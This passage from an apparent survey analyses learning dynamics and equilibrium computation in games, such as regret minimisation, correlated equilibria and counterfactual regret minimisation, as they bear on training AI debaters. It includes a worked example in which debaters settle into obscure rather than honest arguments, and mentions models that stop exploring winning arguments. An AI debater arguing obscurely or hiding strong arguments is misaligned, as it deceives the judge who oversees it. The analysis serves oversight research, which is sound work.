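This argument depends on Alice's probability being exactly right, and Hart and Mansour left approximate equilibria open. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2016) shows that, for any sufficiently small fixed ε, two players with $N$ pure strategies each may need to exchange at least on the order of $N^c$ bits to find an ε-equilibrium, where $c$ is some positive constant. Roughgarden explains in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) that this also limits uncoupled learning, because choosing a strategy conveys only about $\log N$ bits, so the number of rounds must be nearly as large as $N^c$. The bound holds even if the players have unlimited computing power. If $c$ were as small as 0.01, a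 game with $10^{3000}$ strategies per player could still require about $10^{30}$ bits.

### A game that defeats every continuous rule

All these obstacles arise because the players do not know each other's payoffs. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, dropped that restriction and still found a game without a satisfactory rule. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens had introduced the game in 1986:

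| | Bob: left | Bob: center | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: top** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Alice: middle** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Alice: bottom** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The equilibria of this game form a closed loop with six sides. When Alice plays top and Bob plays left, neither can gain by changing. Bob can shift his probability gradually from left to right, and every mixture along the way is also an equilibrium. The same is true as Alice then shifts from top to middle, Bob from right to center, Alice from middle to bottom, Bob from center to left, and finally Alice from bottom to top.

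Milionis and colleagues consider deterministic, continuous rules that turn the current strategies into the next ones and leave the players in place at any equilibrium. They count such a rule as convergent only if some continuous measure of height falls whenever the players are not at an equilibrium and is the same at all connected equilibria. Under a convergent rule, the whole loop of equilibria is at the lowest height in the game, and play moves down to it from every other starting point.

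No continuous rule can do this. The possible pairs of mixed strategies form a solid four-dimensional region without holes. A convergent rule would carry the whole region into a thin tube around the loop and keep it there. But that tube forms a ring with a hole in the middle, and a continuous flow cannot create a hole, just as you can't pull a rubber sheet onto its own rim without tearing it.

The theorem depends on this demanding definition of convergence. Gil Kalai and Venkat Anantharam independently suggested a flow on a disk in which every interior point drifts upward until it reaches the rim, and points on the rim stay still. If the rim is the loop of equilibria, every path ends at an equilibrium. But a path can start right beside the bottom of the rim and end at the top, so no measure of height can be equal all around the rim and also fall along the path. Players at the bottom would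 be unstable, because a tiny error could send them across the disk.

The game is also degenerate, meaning it relies on exact coincidences between payoffs. For example, if Bob plays center, all three of Alice's options give her a payoff of exactly 0. Almost all games lack such coincidences. Milionis and colleagues extended their theorem to approximate equilibria in a non-negligible set of games, but only for rules under which players stay still at every approximate equilibrium. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) had found numerically that the obstacle persists for ε-approximate equilibria with ε up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The obstacle does not apply to random rules, because players who keep jumping to random strategies eventually land near an equilibrium.

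### Rules that converge but are hard to follow

Learning rules that converge to a Nash equilibrium do exist for non-degenerate games. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) describes two families of these rules and shows that both require players to perform an intractable calculation at every step.

In the simpler family, the players pick one equilibrium and move straight toward it from their current strategies. Biggar and colleagues found a fast algorithm that finds any equilibrium on a given line. If a single step could be computed quickly, one could extend it into a line and use the algorithm to find the equilibrium, so every problem in PPAD could be solved quickly.

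The other family uses all the equilibria, and a non-degenerate game has an odd number of them. Parallel cuts through every second equilibrium divide the space of strategies into slabs, each containing one of the remaining equilibria. Players on a cut move towards the equilibrium on that cut. Players inside a slab move towards the slab's own equilibrium, but their direction blends smoothly into that of the nearest cut. A game with only one equilibrium has no cuts, so every step points directly at that equilibrium. In a game with several, the blending means that hardly any step points exactly at an equilibrium. One step from a random starting point would therefore reveal whether the game has more than one equilibrium. Deciding this is NP-hard, so if players could compute these steps quickly, every problem in NP would have a fast randomized algorithm.

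Biggar and colleagues suspect that this is true of all convergent rules. Their Impossibility Conjecture states that if some rule converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game from every starting point, and players can compute each step in polynomial time, then P = PPAD. The conjecture does not follow from the hardness of finding equilibria, because a rule could have easy steps but need exponentially many of them. They proved a weaker version. If players could also quickly compute a measure of progress that improves at every step, finding an equilibrium would become a local search problem, and PPAD would equal CLS, a class that most experts believe is smaller.

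The full conjecture was open when they published it in February 2026, and they give a reason to expect it to stay open for a long time. The natural way to prove it would be to assume that an easy convergent rule exists, query its next step at a few well-chosen points, and use the results to find an equilibrium quickly. This is a black-box proof, because it uses the rule's outputs and ignores how the rule computes them.

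Biggar and colleagues model the attempt as a contest between a prover with limited time and an adversary with unlimited computing power. The prover names points, and the adversary gives the next step from each. The adversary always answers with a tiny step that the prover could have computed unaided, using a well-known rule similar to the one in Nash's proof. Afterward, the adversary invents a convergent rule that agrees with those answers in tiny balls around the chosen points and heads straight for an equilibrium everywhere else. Unless P = PPAD, for any prover there is some game in which the adversary can do this. A successful proof would probably have to examine how the rule works inside, and complexity theorists have few methods for that.

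### Cycles and chaos

Players who do not converge may circle as in Jordan's game, but their behavior can also be far more complicated. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, studied the replicator dynamics, a standard model of both evolution and learning. For a game in which both players have the payoff table $A$ and start with the same mixed strategy $x$, the rule is

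$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\left((Ax)_i - x^{\top}Ax\right).$$

In one simple learning rule, players raise the probability of strategies that earn more than their average and lower the probability of those that earn less. Andrade and colleagues proved that, in a suitable game, this rule can imitate essentially any smooth dynamical system as closely as desired. They built a game in which the players' strategies follow the Lorenz system, the standard illustration of the butterfly effect, so two pairs of players who start with almost identical strategies soon behave quite differently. Each player's average payoff still approaches what the best fixed strategy would have earned, so good long-run payoffs don't show that play has settled down.

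The Lorenz game is artificial and does not show that ordinary games behave this way. But Andrade and colleagues cite simulations in which chaos is typical when games are not zero-sum. Milionis and colleagues mention a study of six learning rules in which cycles of best responses, like the one in Jordan's game, predicted whether the rules failed to converge.

### Which obstacles apply to debate?

Debate with a fixed judge avoids most of these results because it is a two-player zero-sum game, so each debater can infer the other's payoffs from their own. Hart and Mas-Colell made this point about zero-sum games in 2003 and noted that some uncoupled rules converge in them. A developer who trains both debaters has access to both rewards anyway.

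The communication bounds also stop applying, for the same reason. With enough computing power, Alice and Bob could each solve the game privately and reach an equilibrium without communicating, because any optimal strategy for Alice forms an equilibrium with any optimal strategy for Bob. The loop of equilibria cannot arise either, because the equilibria of a zero-sum game form a convex set, which has no holes. Even moving straight toward an equilibrium is tractable if the payoff table is small enough for linear programming.

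Debate's payoff table is far too large for that. It is also too large for the learning rules that provably converge, since these usually track a probability for every pure strategy. Ordinary training is adaptive, meaning that it makes each debater more likely to repeat whatever has just earned a reward, and adaptive rules can cycle even in zero-sum games.

A developer could also lose the protection of the zero-sum structure by changing the rewards. If each debater loses reward for its own unclear statements and its opponent gains no matching bonus, the payoffs no longer cancel out, and the results for general games may become relevant again. The developer would still know both reward rules, but that knowledge helps only if the training method uses it, and standard reinforcement learning typically updates each agent from its own reward.

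A developer can also know the reward rule without knowing the payoffs, because they learn an argument's reward only when a debater makes the argument and the judge responds. In their 2006 paper, Hart and Mas-Colell briefly considered players who observe only their own rewards, and concluded that such players would probably have to keep experimenting even after they seem to have reached an equilibrium. This makes it a more serious problem if a model avoids trying certain winning arguments, a possibility Buhl and colleagues raised. Two debaters whose behavior has stopped changing may be at an equilibrium, or they may have stopped exploring too early.

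## What do no-regret learners converge to?

A learning rule can aim for low regret, which is a more modest goal than reaching a Nash equilibrium. A player's regret is how much more they would have earned over the whole record of play if they had made the best simple change to their strategy. James Hannan showed in the 1950s that a player can make their average regret per round shrink towards zero against any opponents, without knowing the opponents' payoffs. If everyone learns this way, the record of play approaches a weaker kind of equilibrium, and how weak it is depends on which changes of strategy count towards regret.

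### External regret and swap regret

Suppose that the players repeat a game for $T$ rounds. In round $t$, player $i$ uses the mixed strategy $x_i^t$ and the others use $x_{-i}^t$. External regret is how much more player $i$ would have earned per round with the best single fixed strategy in hindsight:

$$\max_{s'}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[u_i(s', x_{-i}^t)-u_i(x_i^t, x_{-i}^t)\Big].$$

If Alice shows heads in all ten rounds of matching pennies and Bob shows heads in four of them, she loses two coins overall. She would have won two by always showing tails, so her external regret is 0.4 coins per round.

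Swap regret also counts changes that depend on what the player did. A swap rule $\phi$ replaces each pure strategy $s$ with $\phi(s)$ every time the player used it, and swap regret is the gain from the best such rule:

$$\max_{\phi}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{s} x_i^t(s)\Big[u_i(\phi(s), x_{-i}^t)-u_i(s, x_{-i}^t)\Big].$$

*Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) illustrates swap regret with a weather forecaster. If it rained on half of the days when the forecaster announced a 30% chance, they would have done better to replace every 30% with 50%, whatever they said on other days. A swap rule can also replace every strategy with the same one, so swap regret is never smaller than external regret.

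The standard way to achieve low external regret is multiplicative weights, also called exponential weights or Hedge. *Games played by Exponential Weights Algorithms* (D'Andrea, Gensbittel and Renault, 2024) describes a version in which the player keeps a weight for each pure strategy. After each round, the player multiplies each weight by $e^{\eta u}$, where $u$ is the payoff that strategy would have received against the other players' moves in that round and $\eta$ is a small learning rate. The player then chooses each strategy with probability proportional to its weight.

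To see why this works, suppose that there are $N$ strategies, all weights start at 1 and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If the player expects to earn $\bar u_t$ in round $t$, the total weight grows in that round by a factor of at most $e^{\eta \bar u_t+\eta^2}$. The weight of a fixed strategy $s'$ grows by $e^{\eta u_t(s')}$. One weight can never exceed the total, so after $T$ rounds

$$\eta\sum_t u_t(s') \;\le\; \ln N+\eta\sum_t \bar u_t+\eta^2T .$$

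Dividing by $\eta T$ shows that external regret is at most $\ln N/(\eta T)+\eta$. With $\eta=\varepsilon/2$, it falls to ε within $4\ln N/\varepsilon^2$ rounds.

The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of $N$. In the earlier example, Bob had $10^{3000}$ ways to plan his reply to Alice's opening, and about 2.8 million rounds would bring his regret down to 0.1. But he would have to update $10^{3000}$ weights in every round. For this reason, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), who study language games such as debate, replace the weights with a procedure that finds best responses. Bob would also need to know the reward every plan would have brought him. If he sees only the reward for the plan he used, reaching low external regret can take on the order of $N$ rounds, as Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2023) note in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*.

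### From regret to correlated equilibrium

Robert Aumann proposed the correlated equilibrium in 1974. A mediator draws a combination of moves from a known joint distribution and privately tells each player which move to make. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium (CE) if no player gains by deviating after seeing their recommendation. For example, Alice and Bob, who prefer different restaurants, could let a coin decide where they both eat. Neither wants to disobey and eat alone, and each gets an average payoff of 1.5, compared with 2/3 in the equilibrium where they randomize separately.

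In a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), players must decide before seeing their recommendations whether to follow them or commit to one fixed strategy. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium (CE), and every CE is a CCE.

No-regret play leads to these equilibria almost by definition. Suppose the mediator picks one of the $T$ past rounds at random and draws each player's move from the mixed strategy they used in that round. A player who obeys earns their average payoff over the record, while a player who commits to $s'$ earns the average of $u_i(s',x_{-i}^t)$, so the most they can gain by committing is their external regret. If everyone's external regret is at most ε, the record is a CCE to within ε. If these regrets go to zero as $T$ grows, the record approaches the set of CCEs.

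The proof for swap regret is the same, except that the player now sees the recommendation $s$ and plays $\phi(s)$. The most they can gain is their swap regret, so if everyone's swap regret vanishes, the record approaches the set of CEs. The players need no real mediator, because their shared history correlates their play. The record may keep moving within the set without settling on one equilibrium.

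### Why external regret is enough in zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, even a CCE reveals optimal strategies. Let $A$ be Alice's payoff table, $v$ the value of the game and $w$ Alice's average payoff in some CCE. Let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the overall frequencies with which Alice and Bob play each move. Alice cannot gain by committing to a fixed strategy, so no strategy earns her more than $w$ against $\bar y$. For the same reason, Bob cannot push her below $w$ when she plays $\bar x$. By the definition of the value, Alice can always earn at least $v$ against $\bar y$, and Bob can always hold $\bar x$ to at most $v$. Therefore

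$$w \;\ge\; \max_x x^{\top}A\bar y \;\ge\; v \;\ge\; \min_y \bar x^{\top}Ay \;\ge\; w .$$

The two ends of the chain of inequalities are equal, so all the terms in between are equal to them too. Alice's average strategy $\bar x$ therefore guarantees her the value of the game, and Bob's average strategy $\bar y$ does the same for him. If the record of play is a CCE only to within ε, each average strategy has exploitability at most 2ε.

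This is the strongest positive result about learning so far, and it applies to debate with a fixed judge. But it concerns average strategies, and the strategies themselves may never converge. D'Andrea and colleagues proved that multiplicative weights with a constant learning rate cannot converge in matching pennies if each player reacts to the other's actual moves. After every round, either heads or tails would have earned more, so the weights shift by the same factor each time, even when both players are at the equilibrium.

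To use the guarantee, a developer would have to save a copy of Alice's network after every round and pick one of the copies at random for each debate. Averaging the copies' parameters would not have the same effect, because a network's behavior is not a linear function of its parameters.

### A coarse correlated equilibrium of dominated moves

Debate can stop being zero-sum, for instance if developers reward clarity or if the judge also learns. Low external regret then guarantees much less. Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, each choose topic 1 or 2 and argue either honestly or obscurely. Each earns 1 if their topics match and −1 if they don't, and arguing honestly adds 0.1 to a debater's own payoff. Alice's payoffs are below, and Bob's follow the same pattern.

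| Alice's move | Bob picks topic 1 | Bob picks topic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Topic 1, honest** | 1.1 | −0.9 |
| **Topic 1, obscure** | 1 | −1 |
| **Topic 2, honest** | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| **Topic 2, obscure** | −1 | 1 |

Every obscure move is strictly dominated, meaning that some other move earns more whatever Bob does. Suppose a fair coin picks the topic and both debaters argue it obscurely, earning 1 each. If Alice committed to arguing topic 1 honestly, she would earn 1.1 half the time and −0.9 the other half, an average of 0.1. No fixed strategy averages more than 1, so the coin-flip arrangement is a CCE, even though the debaters never make an honest argument.

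Alice's external regret is −0.9, so no fixed strategy would have earned her more. This test is too weak because a fixed strategy cannot change with the coin flip. To gain the honesty bonus with a fixed strategy, she would have to give up matching Bob's topic, and the outcome would still be a CCE if the bonus were ten times as large.

A correlated equilibrium rules this out. Alice can replace "obscure" with "honest" while keeping the same topic, which gains her 0.1 each time. If her swap regret is at most ε, she can be obscure in at most a fraction 10ε of the record. Guaranteeing a fraction below 10% therefore requires swap regret below 0.01, and a smaller honesty bonus would require even less regret.

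The example adapts a game from Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, in which the players use only dominated strategies although neither has any regret. This cannot happen in a zero-sum game, because each player's average strategy in a CCE is optimal there, and an optimal strategy never includes a strictly dominated move. It also requires players with more than two strategies, because with two each, every CCE is a CE, as Monnot and Piliouras show in *Limits and limitations of no-regret learning in games*.

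Monnot and Piliouras also proved that learners with no external regret can produce any CCE. In the debate game, Alice and Bob could alternate forever between obscure arguments on topic 1 and obscure arguments on topic 2, with each prepared to switch permanently to an ordinary no-regret algorithm if the other breaks the pattern. Each has vanishing regret against every opponent, because the pattern causes no regret and the backup algorithm's regret vanishes if the opponent deviates.

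Such rules are contrived, and multiplicative weights avoids the obscure outcome even though the general guarantee for external regret allows it. Whatever Bob does, Alice would have earned 0.1 more from an honest argument on topic 1 than from an obscure one, so each round multiplies the ratio of the obscure move's weight to the honest move's by $e^{-0.1\eta}$. If the two weights start equal and $\eta$ is 0.1, the obscure move has less than 1/20,000 of the honest move's weight after 1,000 rounds.

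Viossat and Zapechelnyuk found the same for a broad class of rules under which players choose only strategies that they regret not having used more. Once regret is small, any such strategy is nearly a best response to the opponent's average play. A strictly dominated strategy never is, so players eventually stop using it. This lends some support to the expectation of Li and colleagues, in their work on sensitive debates, that honesty will be easier to train for if it is a dominant strategy.

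The support is weaker when a move becomes dominated only after players have discarded others. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) proves that a family of continuous-time learning rules eventually eliminates these moves too. But *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination* (2021) shows that if players see only noisy payoffs for the moves they make, standard no-regret algorithms can need exponentially many rounds to eliminate them, and so can algorithms with low swap regret. A debater that learns only from the verdicts on its own arguments is closer to this second setting.

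### The price of low swap regret

Low swap regret also protects a learner against manipulation. An opponent who understands how the learner adapts can exploit some algorithms with low external regret. If the learner's swap regret vanishes, the opponent can do no better in the long run than by openly committing to the best strategy at the start.

For a long time, the best algorithms needed about $(N\log N)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to guarantee low swap regret, compared with $(\log N)/\varepsilon^2$ for external regret. In 2023, both Dagan et al. and Peng and Rubinstein independently reduced the dependence on $N$ to a power of $\log N$.

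The algorithm by Dagan and colleagues, TreeSwap, runs many copies of an ordinary external-regret learner at different speeds. Suppose that the learner needs $M=10$ updates to reach an external regret of ε, and that there are $d=3$ levels. The whole run then lasts $M^d=1{,}000$ rounds:

- At level 0, a single copy serves for all 1,000 rounds and updates every 100.
- At level 1, each copy serves for 100 rounds and updates every 10.
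- At level 2, each copy serves for 10 rounds and updates after every round.

In each round, the player picks one of the three levels at random and uses the strategy of its current copy. When a copy updates, it learns from the average payoffs since its last update.

Let $R_i$ be the average payoff of the copies at level $i$. Let $S_i$ be what the player would have earned with the best fixed strategy for each copy's period of service, so that $S_i-R_i\le\varepsilon$. A copy at level $i$ keeps the same strategy between updates, and the time between its updates equals the period of service one level down. Swapping its strategies could therefore raise its level's payoff to at most $S_{i+1}$. The player's swap regret is at most the average of $S_{i+1}-R_i$ over the levels. Each of these gaps is at most ε plus the increase from $S_i$ to $S_{i+1}$, and the increases add up to $S_d-S_0$. Swap regret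 is therefore at most

$$\varepsilon+\frac{S_d-S_0}{d}\;\le\;\varepsilon+\frac{1}{d}.$$

The last step relies on payoffs lying between 0 and 1. Changing strategy more often can therefore improve the average payoff by at most 1 in total, and this improvement is split across $d$ levels.

However, the number of levels appears in the exponent, so reaching a swap regret of ε takes $(\log N/\varepsilon^2)^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ rounds. For $10^{3000}$ strategies and a swap regret of 0.1, the older algorithms need more than $10^{3000}$ rounds. TreeSwap needs about $10^{94}$ if the copies use multiplicative weights with the bound derived above, which is still far too many to run. Both groups proved that, in the worst case, any algorithm needs either nearly $N/\varepsilon^2$ rounds or a number exponential in some power of $1/\varepsilon$.

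For a fixed ε, though, the new algorithms show that CEs can be much easier to find than Nash equilibria. Peng and Rubinstein showed that two players can find an approximate CE by exchanging $(\log N)^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ bits, whereas an approximate Nash equilibrium can require a number of bits that grows as a power of $N$. Both groups also found algorithms for games described by a tree of moves. For any fixed ε, these run in time polynomial in the size of the tree. This had been a major open problem, because the number of strategies is typically exponential in the size of the tree. The result offers little direct help with text debates, because their trees are too large to write down.

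### When independent learning is intractable

Some games, such as Markov games, have descriptions far smaller than their tree of moves. In a Markov game, players act simultaneously, and their actions determine both their rewards and the state in which they act next. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, proved that even low external regret can be infeasible to achieve in these games.

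When players learn independently, each episode adds one combination of separately chosen strategies to the record. If regret is low after polynomially many episodes, the record is a sparse CCE, a CCE that mixes only polynomially many such combinations. Foster and colleagues showed that an algorithm for finding sparse CCEs would also find approximate Nash equilibria of ordinary two-player games, a PPAD-hard problem.

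Roughly, the construction repeats the ordinary game many times within an episode. If the record mixes only a few combinations, a player who deviates can soon tell from the other player's moves which combination is in use and best-respond to it. If deviating this way doesn't raise the player's payoff, the players must be close to a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game at some point in the episode.

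The result holds for three players, or for two if their choices may depend only on the current state. It holds even if the designer knows the game and controls every player. If the designer has to discover the game's rules by playing, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with the number of players, even with unlimited computing power. The construction relies on games that are not zero-sum, so the result does not apply to debate with a fixed judge, which is zero-sum.

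The problem is hard because of sparsity. Researchers showed in 2026 that an algorithm can efficiently compute a correlated equilibrium of a Markov game with a fixed number of players and a limited number of rounds, but the equilibrium it computes is not, in general, one that independent learners could have produced.

### Fixed sets

Until recently, most game theorists regarded CEs as much easier to compute than Nash equilibria. The conditions for a CE are linear in the probabilities, so linear programming finds one whenever the payoff table is short enough to write out. In 2008, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden extended this result to many-player games with compact descriptions, if each player has only a moderate number of pure strategies.

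*Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (October 2026) shows that computing a CE of a polytope game is PPAD-complete, just like computing a Nash equilibrium, so the difference in difficulty can disappear when players have very many strategies. In a polytope game, each player chooses a point in a region bounded by linear inequalities and has a payoff that is linear in their own choice. A short description can define an enormous game, since a 300-dimensional cube needs only 600 inequalities but has $2^{300}$ corners.

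The proof generalizes the idea of a fixed point. A fixed set of a function $f$ is a finite set of points, each of which is a weighted average of the set's images under $f$. If $f$ rotates a square by a quarter turn, only the center stays still, but the four corners form a fixed set because $f$ moves each corner to the next.

Fixed sets arise from a game like Rubinstein's, in which Alice tries to match Bob's point $y$ and Bob tries to match $f(x)$, where $x$ is Alice's point. If the penalty is the squared distance, a player's best choice is the average of the points they might have to match. In a correlated equilibrium, each of Alice's points is therefore an average of Bob's points, which are averages of values of $f$ at Alice's points, so Alice's points form a fixed set.

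A fixed set can be much easier to find than a fixed point. If we start at any point and apply $f$ about $1/\varepsilon$ times, the resulting list of points is a fixed set to within $\varepsilon$. The hardness proof therefore has to limit the number of points relative to the accuracy.

To see how the limit helps, we can replace $f$ with a function $f_\alpha$ that moves each point only a small fraction $\alpha$ of the way to where $f$ would send it. A cycle of $k$ points under $f_\alpha$ fits in a region of width at most $k\alpha$. Since $f$ is continuous, it moves these nearby points in almost the same direction and by almost the same distance. But the moves around a cycle add up to zero, so each must be close to zero, and every point on the cycle is almost a fixed point of $f$.

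In a general fixed set, each point can be an average of many others, so one value of α is not enough. The proof uses several values at once, with the same averaging weights for each, and shows that the set contains an approximate fixed point of $f$ for at least one value. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra supplied this step after the human researchers had studied fixed sets for most of a year.

The limit on the number of points carries over to the theorem about games. If $N$ now stands for the length of the game's description, the theorem applies to CEs that mix at most $N^C$ combinations of strategies, for any fixed $C$. When the required accuracy is exponentially fine, this limit does not weaken the result, because a polynomial-time algorithm can list only polynomially many combinations. For an ε of $N^{-c}$, where $c$ depends on $C$, the paper proves hardness assuming the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. At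 that coarser accuracy, the theorem does not rule out an algorithm whose output grows as ε shrinks, as the list of points does for fixed sets. It also does not conflict with the algorithms of 2023, which are fast only when ε stays fixed as the game grows.

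## Does being zero-sum make a text debate solvable?

Debate with a fixed judge is zero-sum, so the PPAD-hardness results don't apply to it. Both linear programming and multiplicative weights can solve it in time polynomial in the size of its payoff table, but for text the table is so large that neither guarantee is practical by itself.

### Why a zero-sum table is easy to solve

Suppose Alice has to announce her mixed strategy before Bob moves. Bob always has a pure strategy among his best responses, so Alice only needs to guard against each column of her payoff table $A$. She looks for the probabilities $x_i$ that make $v$ as large as possible, subject to

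$$v \;\le\; \sum_i A_{ij}\,x_i \quad\text{for every column } j .$$

In matching pennies, if Alice shows heads with probability $p$, the two constraints are $v\le 2p-1$ and $v\le 1-2p$. Her best choice is $p=1/2$, which gives $v=0$. Bob's problem is the linear programming dual of Alice's, so both have the same optimal value. Roughgarden derives the minimax theorem from this duality.

This method fails in general games because Bob wants to maximize his own payoff, which may not mean minimizing Alice's, so guarding against the worst case no longer gives her an equilibrium strategy.

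### How large the table is for text

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 1,000-token messages is

$$N = 50{,}000^{1{,}000} \approx 10^{4{,}699}.$$

In the simplest debate, Alice and Bob each submit one message at the same time. The payoff table has about $10^{9{,}398}$ entries, and a linear program needs all of them.

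Multiplicative weights would need only 4.3 million rounds to reach a regret of 0.1, by the previous section's bound of $4\ln N/\varepsilon^2$, but it would have to update $10^{4{,}699}$ weights in each round.

Most of these messages are gibberish, but leaving them out does not help enough. Even if only two tokens made sense at each point, there would still be about $10^{301}$ messages.

If Bob can read Alice's message before he answers, he has $N^N$ pure strategies, because each one fixes a reply to every message Alice might send. The logarithm of $N^N$ is $N\ln N$, so the bound on the number of rounds also grows by a factor of $N$, to about $10^{4{,}706}$.

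### Solving the tree instead of the table

Listing whole strategies is unnecessary, because most of a plan covers exchanges that never take place. In the earlier example with 1,000 possible sentences, Bob had $10^{3000}$ plans for replying to Alice's opening, but only a million different exchanges can occur. Backward induction searches the exchanges instead. For each opening, it gets the judge's verdict on all 1,000 replies and keeps the one that is best for Bob. It then chooses the opening that leaves Alice best off after Bob's best reply. The same procedure works for any number of turns if the debaters take turns speaking and see everything said so far. It also shows that such a debate has an equilibrium in which neither debater randomizes.

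Alpha-beta pruning reduces the work. Suppose the solver has found an opening that guarantees Alice a 60% chance of winning. If one reply to another opening holds her to 40%, the solver can discard that opening without checking the other 999 replies. In the best case, the solver always tries the strongest move first. Donald Knuth proved that it then examines exactly

$$b^{\lfloor n/2\rfloor}+b^{\lceil n/2\rceil}-1$$

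final positions in a game with $b$ moves per turn and $n$ turns, as *An Information Theoretic Analysis of Decision in Computer Chess* (2011) recounts. With ten moves and six turns, that is 1,999 positions out of a million.

The exponent halves because a proof of optimal play has two parts, and each has to cover every move by only one player. The solver shows that Alice can guarantee some result by checking every reply by Bob but only one move by Alice at each of her turns. It shows that she can do no better by checking all of her moves but only one reply by Bob to each. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), strong game programs come close to the best case because the first move they try is the best one at more than 90% of positions. For a debate of four messages, perfect pruning would reduce about $10^{18{,}796}$ exchanges to about $10^{9{,}398}$.

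Backward induction does not work if debaters write simultaneously or have private information, because a player then cannot tell which position they are in. Poker has the same difficulty, since a player does not see the opponent's cards. The positions a player cannot tell apart form an information set, and the player must act the same way in all of them. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) for such games.

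CFR runs a small regret-minimizing learner at each information set. For each action, the learner records a regret, which is how much more the player would have earned by always taking that action there. It weights each round by the probability that the player would have reached that point by trying to, given chance and the opponent's strategy. In the next round, the player chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If three actions have regrets of 3, 1 and −2, their probabilities become 75%, 25% and 0.

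Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive local regrets. After $T$ rounds, this gives

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{\Delta\,|I|\,\sqrt{|A|}}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the range of payoffs, $|I|$ the number of the player's information sets and $|A|$ the largest number of actions at any of them. Memory also grows with the number of information sets instead of the number of strategies. The saving is enormous even in Leduc hold'em, a toy version of poker, which has 288 information sets but more than $10^{86}$ pure strategies.

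That example comes from *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), which used a variant called CFR+ to solve a form of poker that people play competitively. With symmetries removed, the game had about $1.4\times10^{13}$ information sets, and the computation ran on 4,800 processor cores for 68 days. The resulting strategy, Cepheus, has an exploitability of less than a thousandth of the big blind (the basic unit of stakes) per hand. Even a perfect opponent could not reliably demonstrate an edge that small in a lifetime of play.

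A text debate has far more possible positions than chess or poker. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) puts chess at $10^{47}$ positions. *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2020) says no-limit hold'em has more than $10^{160}$, too many for CFR to traverse. The right-hand column below shows how long a text must be for there to be about as many possible texts as positions in each game.

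| Game | Positions | Equivalent length of text |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads-up limit hold'em** | $3.2\times10^{17}$ | 4 tokens |
| **Chess** | $10^{47}$ | 10 tokens |
| **Heads-up no-limit hold'em** | more than $10^{160}$ | 34 tokens |
| **One debate message** | $10^{4{,}699}$ | 1,000 tokens |
| **Four-message debate** | $10^{18{,}796}$ | 4,000 tokens |

### How the average can be right when the players are wrong

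CFR has the same limitation as multiplicative weights, in that its guarantee concerns the average of all the strategies a player has used. Matching pennies shows how different the latest strategy can be. Let $u$ and $v$ be the amounts by which Alice's and Bob's probabilities of showing heads exceed one half. Alice's expected payoff is $4uv$, so she gains by raising $u$ when $v$ is positive, and Bob gains by lowering $v$ when $u$ is positive. Suppose both take a small step in the direction that improves their own payoff:

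$$u' = u+\eta v, \qquad v' = v-\eta u .$$

Squaring and adding gives

$$u'^2+v'^2=(1+\eta^2)(u^2+v^2),$$

so every step takes the players farther from the equilibrium, however small $\eta$ is. With $\eta=0.2$, the distance grows by about 2% a step. If Alice starts at 60% heads and Bob at 50%, they circle the equilibrium roughly every 32 steps, in a widening spiral. After 86 steps, Bob is showing heads every time, which gives him the maximum exploitability of 1. Yet over those 86 rounds, Alice's average is 47% heads and Bob's is 48%, because points spread around a circle average out close to its center.

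Bailey and Piliouras (2019) proved in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* that this pattern continues indefinitely. In two-strategy games like this one, unless the players start at the equilibrium, after some point at least one of them is using a pure strategy at every step. Their average strategies still converge to the exact equilibrium. According to *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020), multiplicative weights also drives players to the edge of the strategy space, where they fluctuate erratically.

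Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't reverse it. In the limit of infinitely small steps, $u^2+v^2$ stays constant and the players go around the same circle forever. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proved a general version of this for a family of no-regret rules that includes multiplicative weights. If the equilibrium gives every strategy positive probability, then from almost any starting point the players return arbitrarily close to where they started, infinitely often.

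They concluded that these rules can settle down only if the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium is pure. A debate with alternating turns always has a pure equilibrium, so its players don't have to keep randomizing as they do in matching pennies. But it usually has many equilibria, because two plans can differ only in their responses to arguments that nobody makes. A debater could therefore drift from one plan to another, and some of those plans may handle lies badly.

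### Methods whose final strategy converges

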